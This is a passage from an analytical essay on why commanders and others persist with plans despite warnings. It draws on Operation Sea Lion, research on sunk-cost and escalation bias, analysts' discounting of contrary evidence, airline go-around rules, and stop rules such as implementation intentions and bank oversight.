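On 16 July 1940, after the fall of France, Hitler ordered preparations for Operation Sea Lion, a landing in England to be carried out if necessary. The most important condition in the order was that the Luftwaffe first weaken the Royal Air Force so badly that it could not seriously interfere with the crossing.

The preparations were large and expensive. The German navy had no proper landing craft, so it sent tugs, motorboats, merchant ships and well over a thousand river barges, which German industry relied on to carry coal and ore, to the Channel ports. The army trained men to embark and land. It wanted to land along most of the south coast, but Grand Admiral Erich Raeder, the head of the navy, said that he could protect only a narrow crossing. He had lost much of his fleet in Norway that spring, and at the end of July he advised waiting until May 1941.

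The plan also had decision points. An order of 3 September set 21 September as the earliest day for the landing. The command to begin was to come about ten days before the landing, and the services had to be able to cancel everything until 24 hours beforehand. Hitler put off his decision for three days on 11 September, and did so again on 14 September. The Luftwaffe had not beaten the RAF, and on 17 September he postponed the landing until further notice. British bombers had meanwhile been sinking barges in the ports. On 12 October he put Sea Lion off until the following spring, and it never took place.

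Sunk-cost bias did not keep the plan to invade Britain going, although Germany had already committed a lot to it. Hitler had even told a Berlin audience on 4 September, in answer to British questions about why he did not come, that he was coming. But he lost little by stopping. He could continue the bombing and the submarine blockade, and he was already thinking about attacking the Soviet Union. He also did not have to admit that he had stopped, because the services kept up some preparations as a bluff to keep Britain under pressure.

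Some historians doubt that Hitler ever meant to invade Britain. If Operation Sea Lion was a bluff, dropping it doesn't show that he could abandon a plan. But Germany took a great many barges away from industry for the operation, which is evidence against a pure bluff, since a smaller show would have frightened the British nearly as well. Hitler more likely meant to land only if the air battle made it easy. That makes Sea Lion an imperfect comparison with the Somme, where Haig had a French ally waiting for him to attack.

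Nobody can be sure that the navy's warnings were right, because the fleet never sailed. But a war game at the British military academy at Sandhurst in 1974 ended in a German defeat, and most historians agree that the Royal Navy would have cut off any force that got ashore.

### The cases compared

The table sorts the decisions by whether the warning was right and whether the commanders changed the plan. A case can appear more than once if commanders treated separate warnings differently.

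| | Plan kept | Plan changed or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning right** | The Somme, June 1916 (failed raids and intact dugouts); Arnhem, 10–16 September 1944; the Nivelle offensive, April 1917 | Comet, enlarged into Market Garden, September 1944; the 82nd Airborne's drop zones, May 1944; Sea Lion, September 1940 (probably right) |
| **Warning wrong** | The German deployment, August 1914; Leigh-Mallory and the American drops, May 1944 | The Israeli alert of May 1973 (a defensive precaution) |

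The cell for wrong warnings that changed a plan is nearly empty because nobody finds out whether a cancelled attack would have succeeded. Needless cancellations may be common, but they look the same as wise ones. The Israeli case is included only because the other side would have had to move first, so the warning could prove false.

The table shows that plans are not always carried out after large preparations, since Hitler dropped Sea Lion, and that overruling a warning is not always a mistake. More preparation also did not always make a plan harder to change. The Allies put Market Garden together in a week and kept to it, but they spent many months on the Normandy landings and still moved a division at the last moment.

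The number of cases in each cell means very little. These cases are here because they are well known and differ from each other, so one could fill any cell by looking for more examples of the right kind. The labels also hide differences between cases. Moltke and Eisenhower share a cell, although Moltke kept his plan without weighing the warning and Eisenhower kept his after weighing it carefully. The column for changed plans includes both a retreat and an increased commitment, because Comet's successor was larger than Comet.

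A better test would list every operation an army approved over a certain period, regardless of outcome and including those it never launched. It would record the warnings, changes and losses for each. The airborne operations that the Allies planned and cancelled in the summer of 1944 form a small list of this kind, though most were cancelled because ground troops had already reached the objectives. Friedman comes closer with wars between American or British forces and more than a hundred Native American tribes, which he chose because the opponents, technology and stakes were similar enough to compare. A historian can use such a set to study how commanders formed their expectations across many campaigns, not just the ones people remember.

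## Experiments on sunk costs and persistence

Historians can rarely tell whether a general persisted because of what he had already spent or what he still hoped to gain, but experimenters can separate the two motives by giving two groups the same prospects and different past investments. Staw (1981) asked whether cases such as the American war in Vietnam reveal a real tendency to make bad decisions or whether people read the pattern into events afterwards. Experiments since the 1970s give a partial answer, which is less damning than popular accounts of the sunk-cost fallacy suggest.

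### The plane and the ski trip

In the most famous experiment, Arkes and Blumer asked 48 students to imagine running an airline company that had spent $10 million on a plane invisible to radar. The project was 90 per cent complete when a rival started selling a faster and far more economical one. Forty-one of the students (85 per cent) said they would spend the last 10 per cent of the money to finish the plane. Another 60 students read that the company had spent nothing on such a plane, and that an employee had suggested building one with its last $1 million of research funds, even though the rival's better plane was already on sale. Only 10 of them (17 per cent) agreed.

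As Tan (1995) notes, the problem implies, but doesn't state, that spending the $1 million would have the same consequences in both versions. The prospects actually differ slightly, because the first company gets a plane with $10 million of work already in it, while the second gets only what $1 million can build. To address this, Arkes and Blumer tried a version in which the proposed plane would cost $10 million, and again only 10 of 60 students agreed to spend the money. But a remaining cost ten times higher is itself a good reason to say no. Each comparison therefore changes something besides the sunk cost, the plane in the first and the remaining cost in the second. Sunk-cost bias is still the most likely reason for much of the gap, because the gap is large and the rival's plane makes both projects look hopeless.

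The same doubt applies to Arkes and Blumer's finding that people who had already invested were more optimistic about the plane's chances. The 82 students in the comparison group judged the $1 million plane, and some may have thought a cheap plane was more likely to fail. The researchers also could not tell whether optimism led people to continue or people became optimistic to justify a decision to continue.

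Another of their problems seems to be a cleaner test of the sunk cost effect. Students imagined that they had paid $100 for a weekend ski trip to Michigan and $50 for one to Wisconsin, which they were told they would enjoy more. The trips turned out to be on the same weekend, and they could not return or sell either ticket. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan, the less enjoyable trip.

Two later results in the same paper weaken this finding. Arkes and Blumer gave the problem to 181 other students to see whether economics courses helped. The courses made no difference, but only 61 students (34 per cent) chose Michigan, down from 54 per cent in the earlier result. In another version, a radio station gives away a free trip to either place. Nobody in that story has spent anything, yet 44 of 86 students chose the trip with the higher price. Arkes and Blumer took this as unclear evidence about whether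 it matters that the money is one's own. A simpler interpretation is that many students did not quite believe they would prefer the cheaper trip, since people usually take a higher price as a sign of a better trip.

The problem with the fewest such loopholes is about two identical frozen dinners, one bought for $3 and the other for $5. Both are cooked, a guest cancels, and you can eat only one. Of 89 students, 66 had no preference, 21 would eat the $5 dinner and two the $3 dinner. So some people feel that throwing away the more expensive dinner is more wasteful. But choosing to eat it leaves them no worse off, so using past spending to break the tie is not a bad decision.

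Arkes and Blumer also ran an experiment with real money. They randomly assigned the first 60 people who bought season tickets at a university theatre to pay the full price of $15 or to receive a discount of $2 or $7. After excluding six people who had bought as couples, they counted ticket stubs. Over the first five plays, the full-price group used an average of 4.11 tickets each, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

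This is better evidence than a questionnaire, because the buyers didn't know they were in an experiment and their behaviour differed for about six months. But it is not strong, because a $7 discount had no more effect than a $2 one, and the result depends on comparisons within the first half of the season. When Arkes and Blumer analysed the whole season together, the price people had paid made no significant difference. The study suggests that past spending has a modest influence that fades, but that would still last long enough to affect a commander who must decide within weeks of his preparations.

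### Responsibility for the first decision

Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, studied whether people persist in order to defend their own choices. In a simulation, 240 business students decided how much more money to commit after an initial investment. Some were personally responsible for that investment and others were not, and it had gone either well or badly. According to Bazerman (1984), the students escalated only if they were responsible for the first decision and it had failed. Staw concluded that they were trying to make their earlier behaviour look rational.

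If this is right, replacing a general after a failed attack should lead to better decisions. But other researchers have had trouble repeating the result. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a failed attempt from 2021 and a mixed one from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a study with plans registered in advance, found partial support.

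Arkes and Blumer's evidence on responsibility is mixed too. When they described the radar-blank plane as another company's project, 37 of 58 students (64 per cent) thought the company should finish it, while only 2 of 37 asked about starting one thought it should. Responsibility seems to have added something, since 85 per cent had wanted to finish when they were cast as the president. But most students wanted to finish even with no decision of their own to defend.

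Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, can explain this persistence without assuming that people are justifying their earlier choices. In the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and each additional loss of the same size hurts less than the one before. Suppose a loss of *x* feels as bad as the square root of *x*. A commander who has lost nothing would feel a loss of 9 as 3. If he has already lost 16, losing another 9 raises his total loss to 25, and the feeling of loss rises only from 4 to 5. The additional loss hurts a third as much as it would have at the start, so he will accept it for a smaller chance of success.

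The decision rule avoids this by counting gains and losses from the day of the decision. A commander who still counts from the start of the campaign will feel the losses from each new attack less than those from the last. Prospect theory also holds that people are especially averse to sure losses, and stopping makes the loss certain. On this account, a new commander would do better only if he started the count again, and he might persist just as long if he kept his predecessor's starting point.

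Evidence from outside the laboratory can have other explanations. Biggs cites research on entrepreneurs as a sign that people who started a business are more prone to sunk-cost bias than people who took one over, but founders may also know more about their business or have been more optimistic from the start. Staw and Ha Hoang found in 1995 that professional basketball teams gave more playing time to players they had drafted early, even after allowing for performance. The scouts who recommended those players may have seen something the statistics missed. Colin Camerer and Roberto Weber later reanalysed the data with better controls for this and found a weaker effect.

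### Small effects and good reasons

*Searching for the Sunk Cost Fallacy*, a 2007 paper by the economist Daniel Friedman and his colleagues, reports experiments with a computer game in which participants dug for treasure on an island and could pay to move to another. The cost of moving was sometimes high and sometimes low. Someone with sunk-cost bias should dig for longer on an island that was expensive to reach, although the price of getting there does not affect how much treasure is left. The researchers varied the display and the instructions in several ways and found only small and inconsistent effects.

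This may be because players of the game, unlike people in the plane scenario, made the same kind of choice many times, saw the results, and did not have to tell anyone that they had wasted a company's money. If the bias mainly reflects a wish not to look wasteful, as Arkes and Blumer think, it should be weak in a private game with quick feedback. A commander's situation is closer to the plane scenario, because he makes such decisions rarely and other people are watching.

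The standard attempt to combine the evidence is a 2012 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, by Dustin Sleesman and three colleagues. They grouped the causes of escalation into project, psychological, social and structural causes. The grouping shows how many different things keep people committed, but an average effect for each cause does not show how much of the persistence was a mistake. Project causes include the expected payoff and how close the project is to completion, and a decision-maker who responds to those is following the decision rule.

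People can also have good social reasons for considering sunk costs. In four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that decision-makers earned rewards precisely when they took sunk costs into account. So an official may know that the money is gone and still expect to be penalized for saying so. In the decision rule, this penalty lowers the value of the alternative for him, but not for the cause he serves, unless his loss of standing also damages his ability to lead.

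### Leaders and wars

Most of these participants were students deciding about money. For *Losing Face and Sinking Costs*, Renshon (2015) recruited 77 people from a programme for senior executives at Harvard's Kennedy School. They were mostly American military officers at about the rank of lieutenant colonel or colonel and civil servants at a similar level. He compared them with 64 adults from the Boston area who were similar in age, education and other characteristics.

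Each participant began with $10, held as 100 units of soldiers, and controlled half of an island. On every turn they could stop and keep the money they had left, or spend up to 15 units trying to take more territory. Capturing the whole island would win $200. Renshon set the odds so that players always ended a round in a worse position than they started it, and nobody won the prize.

To test whether the fear of losing status makes people escalate, he randomly assigned participants to write, before the game, about a situation in which they might lose status at work, one in which they might gain it, or a typical day. Those who wrote about losing status spent a little more, but the difference was not statistically significant. It was significant only when he took account of how much authority people had. Less powerful participants spent more after writing about losing status, and more powerful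 participants did not. Among those who wrote about a typical day, power made no detectable difference to spending.

This result appears only in part of the sample, so Renshon goes too far in calling it strong evidence that fear of losing status harms decisions. The pattern was similar across four measures of power, but those measures overlapped heavily. The 141 people were also divided among three essays and two groups, which leaves about 23 in each combination.

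The experiment is also not a test of sunk-cost bias, although he introduces it as one. Every player lost ground, so there was no group without losses for comparison. Some of the persistence may have been sensible. A player who spent the maximum of 15 units risked $1.50 for a chance at $200, which is a fair bet if the chance of winning is 0.75 per cent. A player who did not already know the odds would not learn from a few losing turns that they were worse than that.

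*Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) tested elected politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, including on sunk costs, and found that they had a stronger tendency than other people to escalate commitment. This is the clearest evidence that experience of power does not remove the bias. Renshon's officials, who did no worse than the public, were appointed. Elected politicians depend on public approval, which may get them into the habit of defending what they have already backed, but neither experiment tested this explanation.

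Another experiment dealt with lives instead of money. John Paul Schott, Laura Scherer and Alan Lambert studied two groups of about 85 students, one in 2007 on the Iraq war and the other in 2009 on Afghanistan, according to a university press release, *Death tolls spur pro-war stance, study finds* (Fitzpatrick, 2011). Half the students first answered three questions about wasting past investments, such as whether to finish an expensive lobster dinner that no longer appealed to them. The others answered questions unrelated to sunk costs. Everyone then read a short article about either war casualties or the weather and filled in a 25-question survey about the war. Among students who read about casualties, those who had first answered the questions about waste were significantly more in favour of the war.

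Biggs cites this experiment as evidence that information about casualties can strengthen support for a war, but leaves out that the result depends on the students having just been thinking about waste. Each combination of questions and article had only about 20 students per war, and later researchers have often failed to reproduce the results of experiments from this period in which a short task subtly influences a later opinion. If the result is sound, it suggests that casualties can push opinion in either direction, depending on how people think about them. In that case, a politician who says that the dead must not have died in vain is encouraging people to see the losses as a reason to go on.

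### Analysts who met contrary evidence

In the experiment closest to the military cases, US Army intelligence analysts worked through a realistic battlefield scenario (Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner, 1989, *Expert decision-making in evolving situations*). The experiment did not involve money or lives already spent. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes the design. Working in pairs, the analysts chose the enemy's most likely line of attack from three possibilities and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then received three batches of 15 reports. In each batch, three reports supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the other and nine were neutral. The analysts estimated again after each batch, and at the end they rated how far each of the 45 reports supported or contradicted the route they favoured.

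The reports were evenly balanced between the two main routes, so they gave analysts no reason to become more confident in the route they favoured. Yet the analysts' confidence was generally high and tended to rise. They usually recognised contrary reports as contrary, but gave them less weight than supporting ones. They often rated contrary reports as neutral and sometimes dismissed them as deliberate deception.

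Slightly discounting each contrary report can make an analyst nearly certain for no good reason. Suppose he starts with even odds between two routes, and each report should either double or halve the odds. If nine reports favour each route, the odds should remain even. But if he divides the odds by only 1.5 for each report against the first route, he will finish with odds of about 13 to 1 in its favour, a probability of 93 per cent, without having ignored any report or mistaken its meaning.

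The analysts could correctly reply that a report contradicting a sound estimate is more likely to come from a mistaken or planted source, but this does not justify their growing confidence. If the sources are independent and equally reliable on average, the reports for and against still cancel out. An analyst who uses his estimate to discredit a report, and then uses the discredited report to support his estimate, has counted the same belief twice. Discounting contrary reports is easier to justify when several come through one channel that the enemy may control, as the British feared about the Dutch resistance before Arnhem.

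Cheikes and colleagues looked more closely at how people discount evidence. They sent 24 volunteers, half of them with experience as intelligence analysts, 60 pieces of evidence about the explosion that killed sailors in a gun turret of the battleship USS *Iowa* in 1989. Investigators had proposed three causes, and nobody had settled which was right. The researchers arranged the evidence so that the first half favoured two of the causes and contradicted none. The second half included evidence against all three, but the least against the third cause, friction. The researchers rated the full set of evidence 11 to 2 in favour of friction and about 2.5 to 1 in favour of each of the others.

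The 24 participants gave more weight to evidence that confirmed what they believed when it arrived, and too little to evidence that contradicted it. But their beliefs did not affect whether they judged a piece of evidence to be for or against an explanation. If the same is true of military staffs, a commander who asks whether his officers have understood a bad report may get a truthful yes without learning whether they gave it enough weight. He would do better to ask how much the report changed their estimate.

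The participants in both experiments had only formed an opinion. They had not made a plan, invested anything or reported to a general who wanted a particular answer. So people can discount warnings without having invested anything. This fits Market Garden, where the staffs had invested little in the plan before they began to explain away the reports.

### Whether planning closes minds

If a first opinion is enough to make people discount evidence, planning might make them discount it more. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer distinguishes two mindsets. People in a deliberative mindset have not yet chosen and weigh the arguments for and against fairly evenly. People in an implemental mindset have chosen and are working out when, where and how to act. They look for information that helps them act and become more optimistic about success.

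Researchers usually create these mindsets by asking one group to list the pros and cons of a personal decision they haven't made yet and another to write out the steps of a project they have already decided on. Both groups then do an unrelated task. In a 1989 experiment by Gollwitzer and Ronald Kinney, participants pressed a button and judged how much control it gave them over a light, which often came on whatever they did. Those who had planned a project were more inclined to think they controlled the light than those who had weighed a decision.

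This is relevant to military staffs because the task that produced the overconfidence was a kind of planning. But participants overestimated their control over a light a few minutes after writing about a personal project, which is very different from refusing to believe reports of panzer divisions. In the theory, the important step is making the decision, so a commander may stay open-minded while his staff plans every detail of an attack he might still cancel, and may stop listening once he has decided firmly, even if his staff hasn't written anything yet.

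Dominic Johnson and Dominic Tierney applied the idea to war in *The Rubicon Theory of War* (2011) to explain why leaders who are anxious in peacetime often become overconfident just before fighting. They argue that leaders switch to an implemental mindset once they believe war is coming, and then process information less fairly, underrate the enemy and adopt overambitious plans.

Market Garden and Haig's diary on the eve of the Somme both fit the theory that leaders stop listening to warnings once they have crossed the Rubicon and made up their minds. Montgomery responded to warnings while he was still choosing between Operation Comet and something larger, and rejected them after 10 September. Other cases fit less well. On 1 August 1914 the Kaiser had just ordered mobilisation, clearly crossing the Rubicon, yet a single telegram persuaded him to try to send his army east instead of west.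 The Normandy planners moved the 82nd Airborne's drop zones months after the Allies had decided to invade. These men may not have made up their minds about those particular questions, but if the only sign that a leader has crossed the Rubicon is that he has stopped listening, the theory cannot explain why he stopped.

A direct test would keep the decision the same and vary the planning. Some participants would write a one-page outline of an operation and others a detailed schedule. Everyone would then receive the same report that a key assumption was false, and the experimenters would compare how far each group lowered its estimate of success. None of the experiments described here did this. Arkes and Blumer varied past spending, Staw varied responsibility, and Tolcott and colleagues gave every analyst the same task.

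The nearest evidence comes from an experiment that Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross published in 1980. They gave people two case histories suggesting that risk-takers made either good or bad firefighters, then told them the cases were invented. Many still believed in the connection, and there were signs that writing an explanation of it had helped the belief survive. A detailed plan also explains why events should go as expected, and the staff who worked out that explanation may find it hard to give up.

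Yet detail could also make planners readier to abandon a plan, because evidence can contradict it more easily. Almost any report fits an outline that says the enemy is weak, but one sighting contradicts a plan that says no armoured unit is within ten miles of the bridge. Whether this benefit outweighs the greater attachment probably depends on what the planners write down, since a schedule of movements gives them a story without making their assumptions any easier to check.

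### From students to commanders

Students are a poor substitute for generals in some ways, and telling them to imagine being generals does not help. Renshon cites an earlier experiment in which students asked to act as leaders behaved more like themselves. Experts are only sometimes better. Weather forecasters, who quickly find out whether they were right, are not overconfident, while professional traders are at least as overconfident as other people. A commander gets worse feedback than either group, because he fights only a few large battles in his career and never learns what would have happened if he had cancelled one.

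The small stakes in these experiments are a less serious objection than they seem. Renshon reads the research as showing that having some money at stake changes behaviour more than raising the amount does. But that research compares sums of money, and nobody can run an experiment on how people behave when thousands of lives depend on their decisions. Stakes that high could make a general more careful, or make it harder for him to admit a mistake.

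A deeper objection is that experimenters call a choice wrong because it breaks a rule they chose. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, 1993), a collection on how people decide in real settings, includes a chapter by Marvin Cohen that questions how researchers identify such errors and what harm the errors do. The objection is strong for the ski trip experiment, where choosing the more expensive trip may reflect a sensible guess about quality. It is weaker for the army analysts, because the experimenters had balanced the reports and the analysts were working on a problem like those in their own jobs.

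The experiments therefore test some of the four explanations better than others. Experimenters can isolate sunk-cost bias by randomly varying what people have spent, and the tests that isolate it best tend to find small effects. They can isolate the discounting of warnings by fixing the true weight of the evidence, as Tolcott and colleagues did. Because participants worked alone or in pairs, the experiments cannot easily reproduce how a warning weakens as it passes through several headquarters, each of which may discount it a little.

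Structural lock-in hardly appears in these experiments, because participants can usually stop by giving a different answer, with no ally to consult and no troops already on the move. In real projects, lock-in is hard to separate from sunk-cost bias. Delaware Public Media's *Why don't people give up when they're failing?* (2018) quotes Sleesman on California's high-speed railway, whose expected cost had more than tripled. He gave it as an example of escalation and pointed out that people and businesses had already moved and thousands of construction workers had started work. The moves are sunk costs, but finishing a partly built line is also cheaper than building a new one. To judge how much of the commitment was a mistake, he would need to know what finishing would cost and what else the state could do with the money.

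Experimenters usually try to rule out justified persistence in advance, by making the rival's plane better or setting the odds so that players on the island keep losing ground. They can then count continuing as a mistake. A commander can't know in advance that continuing is a mistake, and these experiments have no equivalent of the general who gives up on a plan that would have worked. An experiment in which continuing was sometimes right would show whether people who persist against bad evidence are also the ones who persist when they should.

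## Whether stop rules and organised criticism work

Battles differ too much for anyone to count how often generals go on after a particular kind of warning. Airline crews, however, make the same few decisions on every flight, and radar and flight recorders show what they did on safe flights as well as on those that crashed. Crews also have a stop rule, train for it and know exactly what to do instead of landing. If a stop rule can overcome attachment to a plan, the cockpit should be one of the easiest places for that to happen.

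### Flying into storms

*An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft in the Terminal Area* (Rhoda and Pawlak, 1999) compared storm and flight records from around Dallas for 63 hours over nine days in 1997. Of about 4,300 arriving aircraft, 1,279 met storms, a total of 1,952 times. Crews that met heavy weather flew into it in 157 of 611 cases (26 per cent) when they were more than 25 kilometres from the airport, and in 266 of 297 cases (90 per cent) when they were closer.

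Part of the difference makes sense, because a detour far from the airport adds little to the journey, while a crew that turns aside near the runway loses its place in the landing queue and, on average, flies a much longer route. In the decision rule, *A*, the value of the best alternative, is therefore lower near the airport. But the loss from failure is higher there, because a crew near the ground has little height in which to recover from a sudden downdraught. Rhoda and Pawlak, who did not interview the pilots, suggest that crews near the airport are also busier and that their radar picks up more clutter from the ground.

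Crews who flew a route that another aircraft had used in the previous ten minutes entered heavy weather in 56 per cent of encounters, compared with 27 per cent for crews with nobody ahead. Near the airport, 211 of 220 crews following another aircraft went in, compared with 22 of 51 crews with nobody ahead. If an aircraft has just got through a storm, that is evidence that the storm is passable. But storms change quickly, and if each crew relies on the one in front, a line of aircraft may depend on the first crew's judgement.

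Crews running more than 15 minutes late also entered heavy weather more often, in 39 of 77 encounters against 79 of 531 for the others. This looks like sunk-cost bias, since the lost time could not be recovered, but a late crew may also have less fuel and more passengers about to miss connections, which makes further delay worse. Widespread storms could also have both delayed the aircraft and left it no clear way round. The gap was smaller, though still significant, when Rhoda and Pawlak looked only at encounters far from the airport (39 per cent against 18).

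### Pressing on to a landing

In *The Limits of Expertise*, Dismukes, Berman and Loukopoulos (2006) studied 19 American airline accidents from 1991 to 2000 that investigators had attributed mainly to crew error. They asked why any crew with only the same information might have made the same mistakes. This is a good guard against hindsight bias, though the researchers still knew how each flight had ended.

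Berman and Dismukes reported in a Flight Safety Foundation magazine article that plan continuation bias was apparent in at least nine of the 19 accidents. They define it as a deep-rooted tendency to continue with the original plan even when changing circumstances require a new one. The term describes crews' behaviour, which could result from discounting warnings or from sunk-cost bias.

On 1 June 1999, American Airlines Flight 1420 approached Little Rock, Arkansas, as a thunderstorm closed in. Controllers reported shifting winds, heavy rain and poor visibility to the crew one at a time. The pilots changed runways to suit the wind, tried a visual approach to get down sooner, then switched to an instrument approach when conditions worsened. They kept adjusting their approach without reconsidering whether to land, much as Montgomery enlarged Comet but kept Arnhem as the objective. In the rush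 they forgot to arm the ground spoilers, which help an aircraft brake. The plane left the runway at high speed, and the crash killed 11 people, including the captain.

At Little Rock the first officer thought about telling the captain to go around, which means to abandon the landing, climb away and try again. If he said it, he said it too softly for anyone to hear. Nine months later, a Southwest Airlines crew approached Burbank, California, too high. At 1,000 feet they were more than 50 knots too fast and descending at over three times the proper rate, and an automatic warning to pull up was sounding. The first officer saw that they were outside the limits but said nothing because he could see the captain was doing all he could to correct it. The jet ran through a fence at the end of the runway and across a street.

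To judge how dangerous pressing on usually is, someone also has to count the crews who pressed on and landed safely.

### A stop rule that crews rarely follow

An approach is unstable if the aircraft is, for example, too fast, too high or off course below a set height, often 1,000 feet. Airline policies usually then require the crew to go around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away. Blajev and Curtis (2017) report in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, written for the Flight Safety Foundation, that 3.5 to 4 per cent of approaches were unstable and that the crew landed anyway in about 97 per cent of those.

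Experience teaches pilots that landing from an unstable approach is safe, because it so rarely ends in an accident. Out of a million approaches, about 40,000 will be unstable, and about 38,800 of those will end in a landing. Suppose the million flights include two accidents, one of which a go-around would have prevented. The chance that a landing from an unstable approach ends in a preventable accident is then about one in 39,000. A pilot who makes 400 such landings in a career has roughly a 1 per cent chance of having an accident that a go-around would have prevented.

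Going around has risks too. Crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's performance limits. If every crew obeyed the rule, there would be about 38,800 more go-arounds and 3,900 more of these outcomes per million approaches, though presumably few would become accidents.

Blajev and Curtis nevertheless argue that going around could prevent 54 per cent of all accidents. They multiply the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing (65 per cent) by the share of runway excursions that a go-around could have prevented (83 per cent). An excursion is when an aircraft runs off the runway, and not every approach or landing accident is one, so the 83 per cent may not apply to the rest. Just over half of the landing excursions also followed a fully stable approach, so a check at 1,000 feet would not have caught them.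 The rule probably saves lives, but fewer than the 54 per cent estimate implies.

The project surveyed 2,340 pilots to find out why crews ignore the go-around rule. Those who had recently made both a go-around and an unstable landing were randomly assigned to describe the last time they did one or the other. On a six-point scale of how risky and unmanageable the situation had seemed, go-arounds averaged 4.2 and landings 2.4. This could mean that pilots land because they underestimate the risk. But the researchers randomised only which event a pilot described, not whether the pilot went around or landed, and pilots who landed safely may remember the approach as safer than it felt.

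Of the pilots who described a go-around, 56 per cent remembered somebody prompting the crew to make one, compared with 13 per cent of those who described a landing. Fewer than half of those who had landed thought their company reprimanded pilots for doing so. Many pilots also thought the criteria were unrealistic. On average, they believed they could correct excess speed or too steep a descent as late as 500 feet.

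Cockpit procedure adds to the problem. Crews typically check the approach once at a fixed height, and after that a pilot speaks up only if he sees something wrong. His silence may mean all is well, he missed the problem or he is afraid of the captain. Blajev and Curtis recommend calls that pilots must always make, so that a missing call is a warning. Under that rule, the first officer at Burbank would have had to say the plane was too fast, whatever he thought of the captain's efforts. A military headquarters could likewise require every battalion to report on the wire in front of it, instead of waiting for complaints.

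According to the Flight Safety Foundation article, continuing an unstable approach greatly increases the crew's workload, which leaves them less able to judge whether it will work when they have to decide about going around. Pilots may also accept a tiny chance of catastrophe to avoid the certain delay and expense of going around, the same aversion to a sure loss that prospect theory describes.

High compliance is possible. A couple of airlines told the project, off the record, that their crews abandoned the landing in nearly 100 per cent of the cases where the rule required it. Nobody had checked these claims independently, and they don't show which of the airlines' measures worked.

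Safety experts disagree about how strict the rule should be. Berman and Dismukes wanted airlines to publish the criteria as hard-and-fast rules, and to train and check pilots on them that way. Blajev and Curtis think pilots would obey more often if the rule left some room for judgement. Their example is a policy of going around if the aircraft has not touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. On a long, dry runway the crew might agree before descending to allow ten seconds, but on a short, wet one they would keep to seven.

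That compromise is sensible because the crew decides on the exception while they still have time to think. Premium on Safety (2020) quotes Curtis on a looser version, in which a crew slightly outside the limits may continue with a "reasonable expectation" of meeting them at the next check. This requires busy pilots to predict whether their own approach will succeed. It would also improve the compliance figures even if no crew behaved differently, so an airline that adopted it would have to measure hazardous landings as well.

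### Rules tied to a cue, and budgets

Airlines impose the go-around rule on their crews, but psychologists have also studied stop rules that people set for themselves. An implementation intention is a plan of the form "if this happens, I will do that", made so that the person does not have to decide again when it happens. Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007), in *Implementation Intentions and Disengagement from a Failing Course of Action*, tested two such plans on 183 people at the University of Hamburg.

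Each participant chose one of three strategies for a general-knowledge test and justified the choice, a step that tends to strengthen commitment. Some then adopted the goal of always using the best strategy. Others adopted the same goal and added either a plan to switch strategy if they received disappointing feedback or a plan to think about how the strategy had been going. A control group set no goal and made no plan. During the test everyone received bad news about their performance. Half of them had been improving until then, and the other half had been getting worse.

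When results had been getting worse, people with either if-then plan, to switch or to think, were more likely to abandon the strategy than people given only the goal or no instruction. When results had been improving, only the plan to switch had this effect. In a second experiment, after a run of bad results, time pressure strengthened the effect of the plan to switch but not that of the plan to think.

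An earlier pilot study found that people with a switching plan gave up a failing strategy more often than the others, though they were no more dissatisfied with it. This kind of rule can therefore work without changing anyone's opinion, which makes it promising when people discount warnings. A commander might still believe that the wire was cut but stop because the agreed number of raids had failed.

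The drawback of a stop rule is that a commander would also stop when the trend favoured continuing. An improving trend can be a good reason to persist, and the people who had planned only to think could take it into account. A rule to stop would probably help a commander more if he had an hour to decide, and a rule to think again would probably help more if he had a week.

Conditions in Hamburg were also much easier than in a cockpit. The bad news appeared plainly on a screen, switching strategy was easy, and nobody else had to agree. Pilots already have a cue and a trained response, but they have also seen many crews ignore the cue and land safely. People are likely to follow a stop rule less if they keep seeing it broken without harm.

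Budgets are another kind of stop rule. Henderson and colleagues cite Chip Heath's 1995 work on them as evidence that limits set in advance can prevent escalation. Heath also found that people sometimes quit when they had used up a budget, even though spending more would have brought in more than it cost. A budget bases the decision on past spending, as sunk-cost bias does, but it can make people stop too early rather than too late. A general who resolved to stop after 10,000 casualties might call off an attack just as the enemy was about to give way. A better stop rule would depend on whether a planning assumption held. Before the Somme, for example, Haig could have decided that a corps would not attack if its raiders had failed to enter the German trenches by 28 June.

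### Changing who decides

A stop rule is weak if the person it restrains also decides whether its condition has been met, as Nivelle did when he broke his promise to stop after 48 hours. An outsider may be a better judge. SKYbrary's *Plan Continuation Bias*, a page on an aviation safety site, notes that warning signs often look obvious to outsiders but a pilot caught up in a plan cannot see their importance. In Staw's experiment, people escalated mainly after their own failed choices, which also suggests bringing in somebody new.

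Bankers who have lent to a company in trouble may lend it more in the hope of recovering the first loan. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) studied this with real commercial loans in *Banking on Commitment*. Closer monitoring of the lenders and transferring the decision to somebody else both reduced this escalation. But some lenders resisted downgrading a borrower's risk rating, apparently to avoid the bank's intervention, and then increased their commitment to that borrower.

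Whether the remedy is worth using depends on how often people evade it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lenders left alone would lend more to 40 of every 100 failing borrowers. With intervention, they lend more to 20 of every 100 failing borrowers it covers, and to 60 of every 100 whose trouble they hide. Intervention then reduces bad lending as long as lenders hide fewer than half of their failing borrowers.

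Evasion also makes the bank's risk ratings less accurate, so managers receive fewer warnings. Similarly, an army that replaced every general who reported trouble in his sector would soon receive few such reports. The solution is to base the intervention on something that the person under review does not control, such as missed repayments for a bank, or reports from aircraft outside the attacking corps for an army.

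The bank study has the advantage of involving experienced lenders and real money. But the loans that received extra scrutiny may have differed from the others in ways that also affected later lending, so the study is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised experiment.

### Imagining failure and appointing a critic

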